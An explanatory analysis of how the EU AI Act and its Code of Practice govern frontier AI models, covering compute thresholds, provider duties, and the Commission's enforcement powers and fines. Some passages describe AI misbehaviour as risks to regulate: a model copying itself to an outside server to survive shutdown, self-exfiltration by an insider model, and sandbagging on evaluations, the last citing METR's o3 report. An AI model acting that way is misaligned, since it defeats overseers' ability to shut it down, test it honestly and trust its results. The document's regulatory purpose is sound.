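# Whether the EU AI Act's enforcement machinery can govern frontier AI risk in practice

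## What does the EU AI Act require of the most powerful AI models?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of its provisions cover products and services that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its fifth chapter covers the large models underneath such products, such as those that run ChatGPT or Claude, and places the heaviest duties on the companies behind the most capable ones. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including with fines.

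Under these rules, a company can release a model without a licence, but it must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and keep the Commission informed. The Commission can check this work. How demanding these duties are depends largely on which models the chapter covers and who decides when a risk is small enough.

### What counts as a frontier risk

"Frontier model" is an everyday term, not a legal one, for one of the most capable AI models in existence. The worry about such models is that they could cause harm on a large scale. The most concrete European list of these harms is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every company following it has to examine.

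One risk is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For instance, a person with no laboratory training might ask a model why their attempts to grow a dangerous virus keep failing, and get answers good enough for them to succeed. Another risk is cyber offence. A small criminal gang could have a model find an unknown flaw in power grid control software, write the attack and run it against forty operators in one night. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This would happen if a model working inside a company copied itself to an outside server and kept running there after staff switched off the original. Harmful manipulation would include a campaign in which a model holds a million private conversations with voters under invented human names and tailors its arguments to each person's fears.

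For weapons and cyberattacks, the test is whether a model makes an attack significantly easier to carry out or significantly more harmful. A model that gets a novice past the steps where novices usually fail would count, but one that only repeats what a library book contains probably would not.

The Act's own term is "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines more abstractly. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition with the latest changes marked. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through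 the products that other companies build on the model.

So the definition is relative. A model that belonged in the category in 2025 may no longer belong two years later, although its abilities have not changed. A harm that much weaker models can cause just as well arguably falls outside the category. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, is broader. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page also lists major accidents, discrimination, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A company that follows the Code must therefore add its own list of risks to the four named ones, using prompts that range from public mental health to the concentration of power.

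### Which models the rules reach

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained core that turns an input into an output. A system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface, instructions, tools and connections to other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

The Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers "high-risk" uses, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or assisting in robotic surgery, which carry their own set of duties. Most other systems face light obligations or none. This method does not work well for a model that can end up in thousands of products, because its developer cannot know them all in advance. The Act instead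 regulates models according to their capability, with two layers of rules.

The lower layer covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. Because that definition is loose, the Commission has added a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, since a model may lack the necessary generality despite exceeding the threshold, or have it despite falling short. The guidelines in practice bind only the Commission, which has said it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

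Under the same guidelines, the duties fall on a model's "provider". This is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original, which very few adaptations do.

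The upper layer covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act itself sets the compute threshold. Article 51, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower marker. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second, nonstop, would need a little over three hundred years to reach the threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running many thousands of chips at once.

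According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, the count includes all computing meant to improve a model before deployment: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the production of artificial training data. It excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer a user's question. This omission matters somewhat because a model can often do more when it has more computing power to spend on an answer. Samwald and colleagues therefore list an increase in that computing power among the changes that should make a company revisit its risk assessment.

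The Act's preamble treats computing power as one relevant approximation of a model's capability, not a true measure of danger, and acknowledges that the full range of what a model can do may become clear only after release. The practical advantage of computing power is that a company knows the figure early, often before training starts. The Act therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, so a failed objection does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider.

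The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 for the upper layer, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can access. Under Article 52, set out on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page, the Commission can also designate a model it discovers when the provider has not notified it.

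The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the 10^25 threshold would last. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, to give companies a fast way to contest the presumption and to look into thresholds based on capability. Article 51 says the Commission must adjust the figure when technical progress requires it, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A threshold that is too low makes a small supervisor oversee many models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold can also be too high, since better training methods get more capability out of the same computing power. In that case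 the Commission can lower the figure or supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and in the meantime it can designate individual models.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in its current wording. The provider must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training and testing, data, computing power, energy use and evaluation results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives this documentation only if it asks. The provider must also give documentation, without waiting for a request, to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect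 and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Some open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but models with systemic risk never are.

The Act mostly requires providers of these models to disclose information. The duties that relate to catastrophic risk are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page has the full text, which is less than a page long.

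A provider must evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or to get around its safeguards. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, calls for this especially before the first release. It leaves open whether the testers come from inside or outside the company, so a company that used only its own testers could satisfy the letter of the Article.

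The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the broadest of the four. It covers risks from a model's development, release and use. Article 55 does not list required safeguards or set a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. That is understandable in a law that has to outlast any one generation of models, but it leaves the central obligation with very little content until someone specifies what companies must do.

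Providers must also keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to AI systems, not models, and covers only harm that has already happened, so a near miss does not qualify. On a plain reading, a break-in to a computer network does not qualify either if the intruder destroys nothing and infringes no protected right.

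The last duty in the Article is to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures as the threats to consider.

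### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code makes these short phrases concrete. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's ten commitments together describe a procedure.

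The company starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four named risks, it defines tiers of measurable capability, at least one of which must be above what the model can do now. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. It must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

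Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It writes scenarios for how each risk could arise, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its risk tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and safeguards may fail under attack. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with development, release or use. It must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again.

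This is much stronger than Article 55, which contains no such stop. But the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Code requires it only to justify them, so two companies with similar models could in principle set different criteria and both follow the Code.

The company must set out this justification in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office does not depend entirely on the company's interpretation. It must also include any reports from independent outside evaluators. A company that used no such evaluators must show that it met the conditions for not using them. The report is due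 by the day of release. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code specifies which attackers a company's security must be able to stop. These include outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They also include insiders, defined to include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Foreign intelligence services are covered only if the company regards them as "expected threat actors", and a well-funded service would easily exceed the €1 million budget. Models weaker than some freely downloadable model are exempt, since guarding them would achieve little.

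The vague "without undue delay" becomes a set of deadlines that start when the company learns its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights, which fills part of the gap in the Act's definition. Follow-up reports are due every four weeks until the company resolves the incident.

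Other commitments concern the company's internal governance. A senior executive with no responsibility for research or products should monitor how the company manages risk, although the company may organise this differently if it can justify doing so. It may not retaliate against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The public gets much less information than the AI Office does, because the company has to publish only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

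Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page says that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 but must show by other means that it fulfils them, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate.

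Signing does not give a company immunity either, because under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A European harmonised standard, a technical norm that standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would carry more weight because compliance with it creates a presumption of conformity. The Code serves until such a standard appears. For the first year, the AI Office also promised leniency and treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. The European Commission stated in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers had signed. In practice, the AI Office will judge those companies' conduct against the Code.

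### Who supervises, and from when

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission. The Act's references to the office mean the Commission, which makes the formal decisions. National authorities in each member state, chiefly the market surveillance authorities, enforce the rules for most AI systems. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and the national authorities, and can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

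The duties took effect a year before the means to enforce them. Article 113 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) applied the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 but delayed the Article on fines for their providers. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while models released later get no grace period. The earlier group includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on sale in the EU.

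The dates for high-risk systems are more recent than the rest. They come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed those rules. The main dates, most of them from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
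| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

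## What can the Commission do when it suspects a breach?

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which sets out providers' duties. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that finds a problem with a model can ask the Commission to step in, but it cannot bring its own case under that chapter.

The Commission's powers range from monitoring to fines. It can skip steps, but some powers have preconditions, which largely determine how quickly it could respond to a dangerous model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a supplementary law of 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure in detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the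 powers took effect.

### How a suspicion reaches the AI Office

The AI Office can monitor providers without first suspecting a breach. Article 89, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, lets it check whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code. Outsiders can also supply information, and the Act gives two kinds of informant a formal role.

A downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, can complain to the Commission. For example, a firm might sell legal research software that runs on another company's model, and the developer might refuse to explain the model's limitations. The firm can file a complaint setting out the facts, the provision it thinks the developer has broken and its reasons. The complaints channel dates from 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream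 providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. People who work for or with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

The general public has no equivalent. Anyone can use the form on the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, but it does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can write to the AI Office, but has no right to be heard if the office does nothing.

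The Scientific Panel is the other formal source of warnings. Under Article 90, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category (European Commission, *Article 90*). An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), so 31 of the 60 experts have to agree. The Commission must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers in response, but it may decide not to use them.

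The AI Office will usually begin by talking to the provider. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The Act also allows the office to open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information or access, or demands measures. The office can skip this step, so a provider cannot delay a case by insisting on it.

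### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). It does not have to suspect a breach first. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request on the panel's behalf. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline. Companies that have not signed the Code should expect more of these requests than signatories, according to Commission guidelines cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

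On the plain wording of the AI Act, a model provider that ignores an ordinary letter requesting information under Article 91 already risks a fine. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Some other areas of EU law, including competition law, distinguish between two kinds of request. A company may decline a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be truthful. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company has to answer, but it can challenge the decision in court. The AI Omnibus introduced this distinction for AI systems, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* page shows, but Article 91 does not include it for models.

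The Commission can send a binding request without adopting a decision, which is convenient for it. It is less clear how a provider could contest such a request, because the EU courts hear direct challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. A request that a company must answer or face a fine probably qualifies, but the Act does not specify whether it does.

The maximum fine for refusing information or access is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the substantive rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no lower tier. Christoph's figures match the Act's separate rule on misleading the authorities about AI systems.

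Information requests are also the only formal step the Commission has confirmed so far. On 6 December 2026, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Testing the model itself

A company's answer to an information request is still its own account of its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate the model directly, after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check a provider's compliance, but only if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground covers only models in the systemic-risk category and does not require an earlier request. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the Scientific Panel, but the AI Office can start without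 one. The AI Office would probably use this ground for a frontier model because it is faster.

The Commission asks for access to a model by formal decision, which must give reasons, name the technical means and set a deadline. The most limited form is access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can also ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its evaluators can inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. The decision can specify a minimum speed and volume of answers, and the provider must remove any limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

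Such deep access matters because a model's answers can mislead the people testing it. Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a test network and it fails. It may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The feedback cites the experience of METR, a research group that tests AI models, which reported in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance. Evaluators who have the model's weights can train a copy on similar tasks and see whether the missing skill appears.

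The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions could prepare its model for them.

The AI Office can have independent experts do the testing. It can find them through an open call, a standing list based on such a call, or public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it judges their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, earlier appointments as an evaluator, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests. A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert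 does not meet the Act's criteria.

A provider that refuses access faces a fine up to the same ceiling. The Commission has no express power to enter a model provider's offices and take what it needs, although the AI Omnibus gave the AI Office a power to inspect for AI systems. So even if the AI Office has enough qualified evaluators, it depends on the provider to give them access.

### Measures, commitments and interim orders

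Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine (European Commission, *Article 93*).

The Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can ask for risk mitigation measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

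If a model gave usable advice on making a nerve agent, a restriction might limit access to vetted laboratories. A withdrawal would stop the provider from offering the model to new customers in the EU, and a recall would also disable it for existing ones. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the same definitions presumably apply to models.

Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, is oddly missing from the list of provisions that the Commission can simply tell a provider to comply with. If a company has skipped the tests that Article 55 requires, the Commission can fine it, or it can evaluate the model itself and then demand mitigation. The Commission also needs an evaluation before it can ask a company to add a safeguard, but apparently not before it can ask for the strongest measure, taking the model off the market.

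The Commission probably could not rely on this literal reading in an ordinary case. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a provider would argue that a withdrawal needs at least as much evidence as an extra safeguard. The Commission's position would be much stronger in an emergency, if it already had incident reports or alarming results from the provider's own tests and had no time for an evaluation.

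Providers have some protection before a measure takes effect. Article 94 gives them the rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. The authority must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure.

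The provider of a model with systemic risk can settle by offering commitments to mitigate a risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition cases in which companies change their conduct without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settling can be quick because it needs no evaluation. The weak point is enforcement. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to fit it under one of the existing grounds. For AI systems, the AI Omnibus expressly makes a broken commitment a ground for a fine.

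The Implementing Regulation adds an emergency power that the Act does not mention for models. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The Commission cannot use this power against a dangerous model if the company has followed all the rules.

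### Formal proceedings and fines

To fine a company, the Commission must open formal proceedings and find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for opening proceedings: breaking the Act's rules for models, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a measure, or refusing access to a model. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the regulation sets no deadline for finishing them.

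If the Commission believes it has a case, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can ask for an extension.

The company can also see the evidence at this stage, but not earlier. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, provided they do not pass the contents on. For instance, if a competitor has supplied confidential evidence about a security flaw, the outside experts can check all of it, while the company's own engineers see only a redacted version. Neither the company nor its outside experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

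The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach was continuous, from its end. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years in total. If a breach ends on 1 March 2027, for example, the Commission has until March 2032 to impose a fine. A request for information in February 2030 would move that deadline to February 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest, plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and certain events can extend that period too.

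The maximum fine is the higher of two amounts. For a company with worldwide annual turnover T:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × T and €15 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million alternative applies and the fine could reach 15% of turnover. The 3% limit is the higher of the two once turnover exceeds €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* reads turnover as that of the whole corporate group, which would expose a laboratory inside a large technology company to a much larger fine. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The percentage is lower than under the EU's Digital Services Act (6%) or its data protection law (4%).

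The maximum fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours companies that are growing fast. If a developer's revenue rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year and the Commission fines it during that year, the maximum is €150 million.

These are maximums, and the actual fine may be far lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

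### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge a fine before the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The review is unusually broad because Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a challenge is slightly risky for the company.

Decisions on access, withdrawal or interim measures get ordinary judicial review. The judges examine whether the decision is lawful, properly reasoned and proportionate, and they can annul it but not rewrite it. They tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but less on whether it had the legal power to act.

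Challenging a Commission decision in court does not automatically suspend it. A company ordered to withdraw a model would have to comply while the case was pending, unless a judge granted a suspension. To get one, the company would need a plausible case and evidence of serious and irreparable harm, and the EU courts rarely regard purely financial loss as irreparable. This gives the Commission a considerable advantage, since the main case could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

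### How the final regulation answered its critics

The Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Uuk welcomed the broad access to models, the power over logging, the interim measures, the complainant's right to comment before the Commission closes a case, and the five-year limitation periods. All of these are in the final text. Uuk's seven criticisms had less effect:

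| What Uuk asked for | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence for experts, with public declarations of interest and a one-year ban on joining a provider afterwards | Partly met: experts must declare interests and remain independent while they serve, and the Commission may dismiss them. It has no duty to publish the declarations, and there is no ban on later jobs |
| Interim measures that expressly cover models already on sale and remain available during proceedings | Not met |
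| Protection for the identity of complainants | No specific rule, although the complaints channel promises confidential handling |
| Grounds, procedure and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments | Not met |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outside groups to submit evidence | Not met |
| Evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk | Not met: the length is up to the Commission |
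| Access to versions of a model without safeguards | No express mention, but the access rules are probably broad enough |

The most serious gap is probably the lack of rules on periodic penalties, which accumulate each day until a company complies. Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation both mention these penalties, but neither sets out when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. For AI systems, by contrast, the text of the AI Omnibus on EUR-Lex allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day. The Commission probably could not have added the missing rules itself, because an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot create a new penalty.

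CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, used the same principle against the interim measures. It argued that the Act allows such measures only for AI systems and that the Commission should delete them from the draft. It also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard first.

The second objection is weak, because Article 94 already gives providers that right, with an exception for urgent cases. The first is more serious. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model when necessary and appropriate, so an interim order is only an early use of an existing power. A provider could answer that Article 93 does not mention orders based on a prima facie finding. The Commission kept the power, and the first company to receive an interim order would have good reason to challenge that power in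 court.

CCIA Europe had more success on procedure. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported. The association wanted at least four weeks, and the final text gives at least three. Providers also gained the right to comment on the choice of experts. But the Commission did not adopt the association's proposal to make access beyond an API a last resort, and it kept the power to have logs disabled.

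CCIA Europe has a point about logging. Logs help a company notice intruders, and an account that can reach a model's weights would be a very attractive target. Its suggestion of a controlled testing environment, with logging that does not reveal the evaluators' work, would probably protect both the company's security and the evaluators' confidentiality. The final wording allows this, because the Commission can disable logs only as far as necessary.

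### Which powers are fast

A request for information is the fastest formal step, because the Commission can send one as soon as it knows what to ask. Binding commitments can also come quickly if the company wants to settle. An interim order takes longer because it needs evidence of a breach and of urgency. Restricting or withdrawing a model under Article 93 also takes longer, and the normal hearing period is about two weeks.

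Mandatory mitigation is slower, because the AI Office must consult the AI Board, obtain access, run the tests and show that the results raise a serious concern. A fine takes longest, because even in a simple case the Commission must investigate, write its findings, wait at least three weeks for the company's reply and consider it. A fine can punish a company for a dangerous release and deter later ones, but it comes too late to prevent the release it punishes.

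The Commission can use its interim power only before it opens formal proceedings. If it discovered an urgent danger after opening a case, it would have to rely on Article 93, under which it is unclear how much evidence a withdrawal requires. Before opening a case, a cautious Commission would therefore decide whether to take interim measures.

### Is recall a credible threat?

Recall is the Commission's strongest power on paper. It is technically simple for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, because the provider can block access from the EU within hours. Recall should worry any company with many European customers, since the company would lose its European revenue at once and could not count on a court to restore it.

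The threat is weaker if the company is prepared to resist. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a fifth of it, €4 billion a year, from selling access to one model in the EU. That is about €11 million a day, so if the company ignored the recall and paid a single maximum fine of €600 million, it could in principle recover the amount in about 55 days of sales, although it would take longer in profit. The Commission could try to fine it again if it kept refusing, but each fine would require a new procedure, and the Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties. Open defiance seems unlikely from a large company with other EU business to protect, so this calculation matters more for a developer with few ties to Europe.

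A recall would also hurt many businesses that have done nothing wrong. CCIA Europe warned that measures against a model could affect a broad range of products that depend on it, and could be technically unworkable for open-source models. The association has an interest in saying so, but it is right about open models, because the provider can remove the official copy of the weights but cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. For hosted models, a recall gets harder with time. A week after release, few customers depend on a new model and most can return to the previous version. Two years later, hospitals and banks may rely on it daily, and the Commission would have to show that the danger justified cutting them off.

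So the threat is most credible against a newly released, hosted model with a documented breach, and least credible against an established or downloadable one. Even in the first case, the Commission would more likely restrict the model than recall it. It could, for example, have the provider turn off the model's ability to act on outside computer networks and leave the rest available. This disrupts fewer customers and is easier to defend in court.

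## Can the AI Office act before a model is released?

The Commission has much less control before a model is released than after. Restrictions and recalls apply to models that people already use, and providers do not need the Commission's approval to put a model on the EU market. The Act also sets no waiting period, so once a provider has notified the Commission and finished its own risk assessment, it can release the model the same day, even if nobody at the AI Office has reviewed any information about it.

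The AI Office can still find out a good deal beforehand, mostly from companies that follow the Code.

### From the training plan to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans a new model for 2027. On 1 February it reserves the chips for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold for systemic risk. Training starts on 1 March and takes 100 days at a steady pace, so the run passes the threshold after 20 days, on 21 March.

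The company cannot wait until then to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the two-week period starts when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold. The preamble, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, says that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computing power up front. The company in the example therefore knows on 1 February and has until 15 February, two weeks before training begins. It could argue that plans change and that it only knows once the run is under way. Article 52 does not specify how certain a company has to be, so in practice the AI Office may be notified some weeks later.

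The remaining deadlines come from the Code:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The company notifies the Commission | Act: within two weeks of knowing |
| 15 March | It finishes its Safety and Security Framework | Code: within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 March | The AI Office has the Framework | Code: within five business days of completion |
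| 1 September | The company releases the model and submits the Model Report | Code: by the day of release |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report if the company gets extra time | Code: up to 15 business days later |

The notification must include the estimated computing power and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. From this, the AI Office learns that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do, which the company does not know yet either.

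The Framework provides more information, including a forecast of when the company will reach its next risk tier, but it describes the company's procedures more than any one model. The company must also explain in it whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead, though the Code does not require the company to give them any.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the computing power used has doubled. It does not have to send the AI Office the results as they come in. If a test in May shows that the model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins, the AI Office may not learn of it until September. Serious incidents, such as an escape of the model's weights, are an exception, because the Code's deadlines for reporting them apply throughout a model's life.

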